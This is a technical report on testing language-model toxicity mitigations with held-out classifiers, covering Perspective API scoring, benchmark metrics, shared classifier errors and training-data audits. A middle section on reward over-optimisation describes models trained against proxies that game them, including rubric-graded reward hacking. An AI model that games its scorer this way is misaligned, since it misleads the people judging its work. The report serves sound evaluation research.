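# Testing toxicity mitigations with a classifier that played no part in building them

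## How toxicity is scored and why the choice of evaluator matters

Language models learn from large collections of web text. Some of that text is toxic, meaning that readers would judge it rude, abusive, hateful or threatening, and a model trained on it will sometimes produce toxic text, even after a harmless prompt. Researchers have proposed many mitigations, also called detoxification methods, which are changes to a model's data, weights or inputs meant to make its output less toxic.

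Whether a mitigation appears to work depends on who or what decides which outputs are toxic. One common test requires 25 outputs for each of 100,000 prompts. People can't read 2.5 million texts, so a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text automatically, usually decides. But researchers also use toxicity classifiers to build many mitigations. If they use the same classifier for both jobs, a lower score may mean that the model writes less toxic text, or only that it writes text this classifier scores as less toxic, even if the classifier is wrong. A held-out evaluator, whose scores weren't used to build the mitigation, can help distinguish between these explanations.

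### From text to score to label

A toxicity classifier gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1. For most of the past decade the standard classifier has been Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built for moderating reader comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is disrespectful, rude or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation, and lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. In the sample request in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, one comment gets a toxicity score of 0.9. The service is scheduled to end on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

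The score reflects agreement among readers more than the severity of the text. If six out of ten raters tag a training comment as toxic, its label is 0.6, according to a copy of Jigsaw's developer notes hosted by the software project ModsysML. A user in a GitHub discussion quotes an example from Jigsaw's documentation, in which a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would indicate that eight in ten people find the comment toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) warn in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scoring 0.7 need not be worse than one scoring 0.5, because the higher score means only that the classifier is more confident the text is toxic. An everyday insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

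How literally to take the number is in dispute. Welbl and colleagues describe the scores as calibrated, so that 0.7 would mean a 70% chance that the text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and hardly any real body of text looks like that. The difference can be large. On a half-toxic dataset, a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a text is toxic. If only 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, the same score gives odds of 4 to 19, and the chance comes to about 17%. (This assumes that the classifier otherwise behaves alike on both kinds of text, which is generous.)

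Researchers turn a score into a label by picking a threshold and calling everything above it toxic. For language model output, the threshold is usually 0.5. Jigsaw's notes, in the ModsysML copy, suggest 0.7 or 0.9 for studies of harassment and 0.9 or 0.95 for removing toxic text from datasets, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. A sentence that scores 0.6 can therefore be labeled toxic in one study but not in another. Hartmann and colleagues complain that papers often leave out the threshold.

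### The standard test

Most of the prompts in this field come from one benchmark, *RealToxicityPrompts*. To build it, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to score sentences from a large corpus of English web pages. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal score bands, since a random draw would have contained very little toxicity, then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the resulting 100,000 prompts are themselves toxic at the 0.5 threshold, and most of the rest look innocuous.

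In the test, the model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Perspective scores each one. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. Researchers now routinely use *RealToxicityPrompts* to compare mitigations, as *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) notes, even though Jigsaw frequently retrains Perspective.

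Papers usually boil the scores down to two or three summary numbers. Average maximum toxicity takes the highest-scoring continuation for each prompt and averages those maxima over all prompts. Mean toxicity is the plain average of all the scores. The toxic rate, which Gehman and colleagues call toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one continuation over the threshold. It is easy to misread as the share of continuations. A made-up test with three prompts and three continuations each shows the difference:

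| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Maximum | Mean | Any above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | no |
| C | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | yes |

Average maximum toxicity is (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.55. Mean toxicity is 0.33. The toxic rate is two prompts out of three, or 0.67, although only three of the nine continuations score above the threshold. Suppose a mitigation lowers the 0.60 under prompt A to 0.45 and changes nothing else. The toxic rate halves to 0.33, but average maximum toxicity falls only to 0.50 and mean toxicity only to 0.32.

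Published results show a similar pattern, in which a method that targets a threshold does best on the metric that counts threshold crossings. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents TIDE, which keeps adjusting a model's input until the continuation's toxicity score falls below 0.5. On the "challenging" prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, TIDE cut GPT-2 Large's toxic rate from 0.639 to 0.003, while a rival method, DeStein, reached 0.062. DeStein did better on average maximum toxicity, with 0.116 to TIDE's 0.156, though its text was less fluent.

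The number of continuations also affects measured toxicity. If each continuation independently has a 3% chance of being toxic, a prompt counts as toxic about 9% of the time with three continuations and 53% of the time with 25. Saglam and Kalogerias drew three continuations per prompt and Gehman and colleagues drew 25, so their toxic rates aren't directly comparable. In the 2020 paper, one slow method got ten continuations per prompt while the others got 25, which by itself would tend to lower its maximum toxicity.

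There are also reasons to doubt individual scores. Welbl and colleagues note that 20 tokens can be too little context for a judgement, and that a hard cut-off can split a word and leave a fragment that looks like a swearword. Perspective was also trained on people's comments, which model output only partly resembles. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, and Perspective's ratings matched theirs on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% in support of their threshold, but the 80% is more relevant to machine-written text.

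### Where a classifier enters the mitigation

Data filtering removes toxic documents before training begins. Welbl and colleagues scored C4, a large web corpus, with Perspective and dropped every document that scored above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, either on text chosen for being non-toxic or with a reward for non-toxic output.

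Steered decoding leaves the weights alone and, at each step of writing, lowers the probability of tokens that are likely to lead somewhere toxic, usually with the help of a second, auxiliary model. Other methods change the activations, the model's internal state as it writes, and push them away from a direction that researchers have associated with toxic text. (The boundary is loose. PPLM, a well-known method from 2020, edits activations with the help of a small toxicity classifier, and most authors file it under decoding.)

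TIDE is one of the newer methods that change the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. It makes several copies of the embeddings with random noise added, has the model write a continuation from each, and scores the continuations for toxicity. It uses the differences in score to estimate which direction lowers toxicity, moves the embeddings a small step that way, and repeats. About three rounds are usually enough, and the changed embeddings still decode to the original prompt.

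A few mitigations need no classifier. One that Gehman and colleagues tested bars the model from producing any word on a list of slurs and profanities. Most mitigations do need one, whether to sort documents, choose examples or supply the signal that steers the model. A classifier used in any of these ways is a construction classifier. TIDE is the clearest case, because the Perspective score is the quantity it lowers. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that their method, unlike its rivals, has access to the "ground-truth oracle" while it runs. But Perspective has known errors, so it is not the ground truth, and a method that can query it directly is well placed to exploit those errors.

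### One tool at both ends

Hartmann and colleagues argue that this overlap runs through the whole field. In their account, researchers use Perspective's scores as training labels, remove text it flags from language models' training data, and then evaluate the resulting models with Perspective or with a benchmark whose labels came from it. As a result, a single system's threshold becomes the working definition of toxicity.

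In RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective both to build a mitigation and to test it. They ranked web documents by Perspective score and continued GPT-2's training on the lowest-scoring 2% (about 150,000 documents). They then used Perspective to score the model's output on prompts that they had also sampled by Perspective score. On non-toxic prompts, the toxic rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23. They kept the training documents separate from the prompts so that the model could not have memorised the test, but this does not address the use of the same scorer for training and testing.

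When the same classifier filters the training data and scores the model's output, its errors carry over into the test. Toxicity classifiers have a well-documented tendency to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Filtering with such a classifier removes these sentences from the training data, so the model learns to write fewer of them and its measured toxicity falls. Classifiers also often give low scores to hateful text that depends on background knowledge. That text stays in the training data, and when the model reproduces it, the test gives it a low score again.

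Much of the fall from 0.48 to 0.23 may be real, because nearly any reader would probably find documents from the bottom 2% of Perspective scores milder than average. But Perspective was used both to select the documents and to score the result, so its scores can't show how much of the fall is real.

Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 use it as a baseline for other classifiers to beat, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 use it to measure toxicity in online discussion for social science, and 29 use it to filter training data. The other 18 critique the tool itself. So 90 of the 241 papers, or 37%, use Perspective either to filter a language model's training data or to evaluate the model.

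Those counts cannot show how many studies used Perspective for both building and grading, because the survey gives each paper only one label. For instance, Hartmann and colleagues name *RealToxicityPrompts* as an example of evaluation, but *RealToxicityPrompts* also used the tool to pick training text. Hartmann and colleagues concede in their limitations section that the case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and the bibliographic search, and that they have not quantified it. Testimony from industry also suggests a loop but is no more exact. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew (2023) that companies like Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. She did not claim that any of them had done both for the same model.

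Welbl and colleagues recognized this problem early but only partly avoided it. To filter the model's output, they trained a separate classifier so that they would not use Perspective for both filtering and evaluation. The model writes up to four continuations, and the filter returns the first with a low enough toxicity score. But they filtered their training data with Perspective, explaining in a footnote that it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation. That match makes Perspective a sensible choice if the aim is a good score, but it is also a reason to use another evaluator to learn whether the text became less toxic.

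### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Authors often report that a mitigation generalises, which can mean that it keeps working on new prompts, on new models, or under new evaluators. Saglam and Kalogerias tested all three. They ran TIDE on prompts from three datasets, two of them unrelated to RealToxicityPrompts, and on four models from different developers, with 774 million to 8 billion parameters. In a supplementary experiment, TIDE still optimised against Perspective, but they scored the outputs with Detoxify, an open-source classifier from the company Unitary.

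Testing a mitigation on new prompts and new models is useful, but it does not replace testing with a different evaluator. If Perspective scores the output in every run, the same mistakes affect the results for every dataset and model, and a mitigation that exploits them will appear to generalise perfectly. Only an evaluator that does not make the same mistakes can expose this. From here on, this report examines whether a mitigation's success carries over to new evaluators.

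## What agreement between two classifiers can prove

Suppose a model's Perspective toxicity scores fall by half after a mitigation, and a held-out classifier shows nearly the same drop. This agreement is evidence that the model became less toxic only if the held-out classifier would have shown a different result had the model stayed as toxic as before.

### What the flagged share measures

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are truly toxic. An evaluator's sensitivity, s, is the share of toxic outputs that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of non-toxic outputs that it flags by mistake. Toxic outputs contribute sp to the flags and non-toxic outputs contribute f(1 − p), so the share of all outputs that the evaluator flags is

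q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, apply this expression to language models that grade other models' outputs. The same problem arises in epidemiology, where *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) warns that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, solves the equation for p and gives p = (q − f)/(s − f).

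An evaluator that gets the level of toxicity wrong can still be useful for comparing toxicity before and after a mitigation. Suppose it flags a share s of toxic texts and a share f of non-toxic texts. If s and f stay fixed, the measured toxicity rate q falls by (s − f) times the fall in the true rate p. With s = 0.85 and f = 0.05, a real drop of 20 percentage points appears as a drop of 16. The comparison is unreliable if s or f changes between the two measurements.

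The sensitivity s can change even when the evaluator stays the same, because it is an average over the kinds of toxic text that a model writes. Imagine a classifier that catches 95% of open insults and 35% of veiled ones. If five out of six toxic outputs are open insults, its sensitivity is 0.85. Suppose someone optimises a mitigation against this classifier, and the model learns to replace every open insult with a veiled one. The model is as toxic as before, but the classifier's sensitivity has dropped to 0.35. Shen and colleagues note that a judge's reliability is rarely uniform across outputs, so they estimate s and f separately for different groups of outputs.

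This invented example adds two held-out classifiers. One shares training sources with the construction classifier and has a milder form of the same weakness, so its sensitivity falls to 0.50 after the mitigation. The other is unrelated to the construction classifier and catches 85% of both kinds of insult. Before the mitigation, p is 0.40 and every evaluator has s = 0.85 and f = 0.05, so each gives a rate of 0.37.

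| Evaluator | s after mitigation | q if p falls to 0.20 | q if p stays at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction classifier | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Held-out, shared sources | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Held-out, unrelated | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

In the last column, the true toxicity rate is still 40%, yet the construction classifier shows a 54% reduction and the related evaluator shows 38%. A researcher who had only those two numbers would probably conclude that the mitigation works, just a bit less well than it first seemed. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates wouldn't help, because it would turn 0.23 into an estimate of 22.5% toxic outputs.

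If toxicity really does halve, the unrelated evaluator shows a 43% reduction, somewhat too little, because the false positives don't go away. The related evaluator shows 62%. With f fixed, and with 0 and 1 marking values before and after, the fall in q has two parts:

(s₀ − f)(p₀ − p₁) + (s₀ − s₁)p₁.

For the related evaluator, the real fall in toxicity accounts for 0.16 of the measured drop and lost sensitivity for 0.07, but the researcher sees only the total, 0.23.

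A change in f can mislead in the same way. For example, when filtering removes harmless mentions of minority identities, the classifier produces fewer false positives. This matters most when toxicity is rare. If p is 0.02, an evaluator with s = 0.85 and f = 0.05 flags 6.6% of outputs, and about three quarters of those flags are mistakes. If f then drops to 0.02, the flagged share falls by about 45% even though toxicity hasn't changed.

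### Errors that coincide

The two held-out evaluators in the example started out equally accurate, but they differ in whether their errors tend to fall on the same texts as the construction classifier's errors. Here, two evaluators are independent if their errors have zero covariance given the truth, which statisticians call conditional independence. Among toxic texts, knowing that one evaluator missed a text then doesn't help you predict whether the other missed it, and the same is true of false alarms among non-toxic texts.

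Medicine and veterinary science have a long literature on it, because doctors and vets often have several imperfect tests and no perfect one. *Prevalence of respiratory disease in Irish preweaned dairy calves*, which compares ultrasound with clinical scoring, includes a formula that carries over directly. If c is the covariance among truly toxic texts, both evaluators miss a share

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + c

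of them. Take s₁ = s₂ = 0.8. With c = 0, both miss 4% of toxic texts. With c = 0.10, both miss 14%. Each evaluator still misses 20% on its own, so its accuracy gives no hint of the difference. But when the first evaluator misses a text, the second also misses it 20% of the time in the independent case and 70% of the time in the other.

A second test therefore adds less than its accuracy suggests, as Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) point out in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. Here, flagging a text whenever either evaluator flags it would catch 96% of toxic texts if c = 0 but only 86% if c = 0.10.

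Covariance also determines how badly a mitigation can fool a held-out evaluator. Suppose a mitigation replaces every toxic output that the construction classifier flags with a toxic output that it misses, drawn from the kinds of text the model already writes. The held-out evaluator now faces only the construction classifier's misses, and its sensitivity on those is

s₂ − c/(1 − s₁).

With zero covariance, the held-out evaluator's detection rate is still 0.8, and it correctly shows no improvement. With a covariance of c = 0.10, the rate falls to 0.8 − 0.10/0.20 = 0.30, so the evaluator misses most of the toxicity.

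*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common causes of covariance between tests. The tests may work in a similar way, for instance by measuring the same biomarker, or the sensitivity of every test may depend on how severe the condition is. Both causes can affect toxicity classifiers, and the effect of severity is harder to remove. Suppose two classifiers each catch 95% of open insults and 35% of veiled ones, and their errors are independent within each kind. With five open insults to every veiled one, the covariance over the whole mix is still 0.05, because veiled insults are hard for both classifiers.

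*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) used simulations to study tests that share an outside influence, and found that ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias when the influence was moderate. This is somewhat reassuring, but I would be slow to apply it to mitigations.

 A patient's illness doesn't change to suit the test, whereas optimisation moves a model's output towards the very texts that the construction classifier misses.

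### Why high agreement proves little

A natural way to compare two classifiers is to count how often they give the same label, but this count can be high simply because both rarely flag anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (a − e)/(1 − e), where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if the labels were independent. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

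But "chance" here means the agreement expected from unrelated labels, so agreement above chance doesn't show whether the errors are unrelated. Two good classifiers should agree far more often than chance because both are usually right. As an example, two invented pairs of classifiers each label 20,000 texts, half of them toxic. In the accurate pair, each classifier labels 95% of the toxic texts and 95% of the non-toxic texts correctly, and the errors are independent. In the weaker pair, each classifier labels only 80% of each group correctly, and the errors have a covariance of 0.1125 within each group.

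| | Accurate pair, independent errors | Weaker pair, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 9,050 | 9,050 |
| Only the first flags | 950 | 950 |
| Only the second flags | 950 | 950 |
| Neither flags | 9,050 | 9,050 |
| Toxic texts that both miss | 25 | 1,525 |

Raw agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.81 for both pairs. The top four rows are identical, so no statistic that uses only the two sets of labels can distinguish the pairs. Yet with the weaker pair, a mitigation could leave 61 times as many toxic texts that neither classifier detects. Low agreement wouldn't prove independence either, since one of the classifiers may just be inaccurate.

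Agreement above the level expected from the evaluators' accuracies would reveal the shared errors. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* defines dependence as the share of cases in which both tests are right, given the true status, minus the product of their accuracies. For the weaker pair, that is 0.7525 − 0.64 = 0.1125. The calculation needs the true status of each text, which in practice means human labels.

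Without labels, researchers have to judge whether tests share errors from what they know about how the tests work. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* compares four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two are ELISAs, which measure the same biological process, so the analysis allows for shared errors between them. It treats the ELISAs as independent of the other two tests, a PCR test and a bacterial culture. For toxicity classifiers, the comparable information is where their training texts and labels came from.

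A majority vote among three evaluators doesn't remove the difficulty. In the earlier example with no real improvement, two of the three show a large fall in toxicity, and the third correctly shows none. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, examined how dependent errors affect a statistical method that estimates accuracy without a perfect test to compare against. When two of three evaluators share errors, such methods tend to overrate the accuracy of those two and underrate that of the third.

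### What happens when a proxy becomes the target

The best evidence on how optimisation changes a scorer's reliability comes from work on reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. Developers then train a language model to score well on it, much as they might train one to score well on a toxicity classifier. If this training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

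Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time while tracking the gold score.

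They optimised the proxy score with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

To say how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for the best of four answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score follows

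- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they wear away. By the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

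Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the shift towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Random noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, optimisation would partly select answers that the noise happened to favour, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

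In this experiment the gold model's scores were correct by definition, but a held-out toxicity classifier can be wrong, and it may share the errors of the classifier it is meant to check. Gao and colleagues caution that their setup might not carry over to the real world because reward models are substantially correlated.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of that correlation. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds. On ordinary validation data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate. They then used one reward model to pick the best of n outputs and had the others score the winners. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked them gave the winners clearly higher scores than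 reward models from other runs did. The models from the same run correspond to the related evaluator in the invented example, and their only relation to the model that picked the winners was the shared pretraining run.

Even the models from different runs shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged several reward models, hoping their mistakes would cancel out. This helped, but language models trained against the averages still developed some faults that every reward model in the average rewarded. Summarisers tuned for factual accuracy, for instance, wrote summaries that were too short.

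Later work has found over-optimisation outside the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) replaces the gold model, which could itself make errors, with an exact check of both the final answer and the process behind it. Training against one degraded checker brought the reported score to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. However, training against a language model judge, which is also an imperfect scorer, raised the true score to 0.865 in the same experiments.

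Which errors a scorer makes seems to matter more than how many. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two repairs to an automatic checker that removed the same number of errors, yet the models trained with the repaired checkers differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. It also cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which noise in up to 20% of a checker's verdicts lowered accuracy by less than one point. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the harmful errors are those among the highest-scoring answers, because optimisation moves the model towards those answers.

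The true reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyzes a model small enough to calculate exactly, in which the true reward starts at 0.31. It climbed to about 0.67 and then sank to 0.40 when the proxy overrated rare bad outputs, but it fell from the start when the proxy overrated a bad output that was already common. A toxicity classifier that misses a common kind of veiled insult could resemble the second case, and stopping early would then not prevent the decline.

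Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit that depends on the proxy's training data. They repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%, so adding labels from the same source is a slow way to make a scorer safe to optimise against.

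The recent study closest to a held-out toxicity test is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to award credit against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A panel of three stronger models from different developers checked the credits. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by GPT-4o-mini that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a more accurate grader, it stayed below 30% and showed no upward trend.

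However, the panel used the same rubrics as the grader. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who compared whole answers without it preferred the original model, even though the training had used the more accurate grader. Three evaluators from three companies therefore shared an error that came from the rubrics they all applied. Toxicity classifiers built on the same definition of toxicity could share an error in the same way.

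### Validation by different methods

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem too. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) asked how anyone could know that a test of honesty, for example, measures honesty. Their answer was convergent validation, "a confirmation by independent measurement procedures".

On one view, agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, and agreement between two very different methods shows validity, with a continuum in between. Agreement between two toxicity classifiers with the same labels and similar designs is therefore mostly evidence of reliability. It shows that the procedure gives stable answers, but those answers could still be wrong.

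In Campbell and Fiske's account, every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's character by peer ratings and by a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The peer ratings may largely have reflected how raters felt about a child in general, so the high correlation between them does not show that courteous children are honest.

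Campbell and Fiske recommend detecting this by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. Scores for the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits. Researchers could apply this rule to toxicity by also scoring each output for profanity. If the first classifier's toxicity scores correlate as strongly with the second's profanity scores as with the second's toxicity scores, the two classifiers may be agreeing mostly about swearing.

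### When independence is only partial

Nobody can guarantee zero covariance, because toxicity classifiers all learn from human language and human judgements, and some texts are hard for every one of them. A held-out test may still be useful. Campbell and Fiske regarded independence in their own field as a matter of degree, and held that some evaluation is possible even with partly dependent methods.

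The table below applies the formula for the held-out evaluator's sensitivity to a mitigation that removes no toxicity and moves all of it into texts that the construction classifier misses. Both classifiers start with s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, and 40% of outputs are toxic. Before the mitigation, the held-out evaluator flags 35% of outputs.

| Error covariance c | Held-out sensitivity afterwards | Held-out q afterwards | Spurious reduction |
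|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 57% |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0.03 | 91% |

At a covariance of 0.16, the two classifiers miss exactly the same toxic texts, and the held-out test is worthless. At 0.02, the test is imperfect but informative, because shared errors can account for only a small part of a 40% reduction measured by the held-out classifier. At 0.10, they could account for all of it. These limits assume that the mitigation only changes how often the model writes each kind of text it already produces. A mitigation that leads to new kinds of text may expose classifier errors that nobody has measured.

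A held-out test can refute a claimed fall in toxicity more firmly than it can confirm one. Suppose the construction classifier shows a large fall but the held-out evaluator still reports 0.37, as the unrelated one did in the first example. If toxicity had in fact halved, from 0.40 to 0.20, even an evaluator that caught every toxic output would report only 0.24 with a false-positive rate of 5%. To reach 0.37, that rate would have to rise to at least 21%. This could happen, for instance if the model now writes condemnations of abuse that a crude classifier flags, but a researcher could check by reading some of the flagged outputs. A false confirmation requires only one blind spot that both classifiers share.

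The refutation holds only if the held-out evaluator is valid. If toxicity halved, the result from an evaluator with s = 0.10 and f = 0.05 would fall only from 0.07 to 0.06, and that small change would reflect the evaluator's weakness more than the mitigation's effect. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods fail to agree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The last is a real possibility for toxicity. If one classifier learned from labels for insults and the other from labels for hatred of particular groups, both could be right while disagreeing about a mitigation that reduced only insults.

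## Tracing the training sources of the mitigation and the evaluator

Measuring whether two classifiers make the same mistakes takes human labels, which most researchers testing a mitigation don't have. But they can usually find out what data each classifier learned from, which is the source of many of its mistakes. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the language model BERT to detect toxicity in Wikipedia comments. Of the words that most influenced its predictions, 23% referred to protected attributes such as race or sexual orientation.

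Greco and colleagues then adjusted the training data to weaken the link between these words and the toxic label, and retrained the model. Its reliance on the words fell by 60%, and its accuracy rose slightly. Only the data had changed, so much of the reliance must have come from there, and another classifier trained on the same comments would probably have it too.

A source audit checks for this kind of overlap before anyone scores an output. The auditor lists every toxicity judgement that went into the mitigation and into each rival method, then compares these lists with the evaluator's training sources.

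### Where toxicity judgements enter a mitigation

Most of the examples here come from three methods. *DExperts* (2021) combines a model's next-word predictions with those of two helper models, an expert trained on non-toxic text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text. *GOODTRIEVER* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) replaces the helpers with two collections of stored comments. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) reduces the activation of the neurons that respond most to toxic sentences.

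| Point of entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or search signal | The classifier whose score the method tries to lower | TIDE queries Perspective while it runs |
| Training labels | Who or what marked the examples as toxic | Pozzobon and colleagues store comments labelled by Jigsaw's crowd workers |
| Data filter | The classifier and its cut-off | Gehman and colleagues kept the 2% of documents that Perspective scored lowest |
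| Choice of neurons or directions | The labelled sentences that picked them out | Suau and colleagues used 2,500 Jigsaw sentences |
| Choice of prompts | The classifier that sorted them | Gehman and colleagues sampled prompts by Perspective score |
| Tuning | The score that decided between settings | *DExperts* chose a rival's settings partly by toxicity reduction |
| Early stopping and choice of checkpoint | The score that ended the training or picked the saved version | Keeping whichever saved version scores lowest |

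Tuning is easy to overlook because papers tend to mention it in an appendix. *DExperts* gives the step size and number of iterations it used for PPLM, a rival method, and explains that they offered "the best tradeoff between toxicity reduction and output fluency". *Whispering Experts* used its final evaluator for some of the tuning. For each rival with an adjustable setting, Suau and colleagues report the setting that gave the lowest toxicity score while raising perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by less than 2 points. The evaluator was therefore no longer held out for those rivals. This favored the rivals, since the proposed method has no setting to tune, although the researchers did use the same toxicity score to compare designs while developing it.

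Prompts are a milder case, since the same prompts are used before and after the mitigation. They still matter when a paper reports separate results for "non-toxic" prompts, meaning those that Perspective scored at 0.5 or below. A prompt containing a veiled slur counts as non-toxic if Perspective misses the slur.

The auditor should trace each entry back to the original labels, because one source can go by several names. Civil Comments, the "Jigsaw Unintended Bias" dataset and the data from Jigsaw's 2019 Kaggle competition are the same collection of comments from news sites, and CivilComments-WILDS is a subset of it. If a paper takes its training examples from one of these and its evaluator from another, the mitigation and the evaluator can look more independent than they are.

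Each rival method also needs its own list of training sources. Suau and colleagues point out that DExperts was trained on Jigsaw's data and that Jigsaw also built Perspective, so Perspective might favour DExperts over methods trained on other data. This kind of bias can make a ranking unfair even if every method in it reduces toxicity.

### What the common classifiers learned from

The next table covers the classifiers that researchers most often use as evaluators and that were trained on real comments or posts. An appendix to *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) describes the data and base model for three of them. Hartmann and colleagues describe the training data of Perspective and Detoxify. RoBERTa is a later model in the same family as BERT.

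| Classifier | Training data | Who labelled it | What it detects | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 38 million records in 18 languages | Raters whom Jigsaw has not described | Toxicity, with separate scores for insults, threats and so on | Proprietary, with no fixed version |
| Detoxify, toxic-bert | Jigsaw's Kaggle data | Crowd workers for Jigsaw | Toxicity | BERT |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" model | Civil Comments (1.8 million comments) | Crowd workers for Jigsaw | Toxicity and six subtypes | RoBERTa |
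| s-nlp/roberta_toxicity_classifier | 160,000 Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments | Crowd workers for Jigsaw | Toxicity | RoBERTa |
| TweetEval offensive | OLID (about 12,000 tweets) | OLID's own annotators | Offensive language | RoBERTa, trained further on 58 million tweets |

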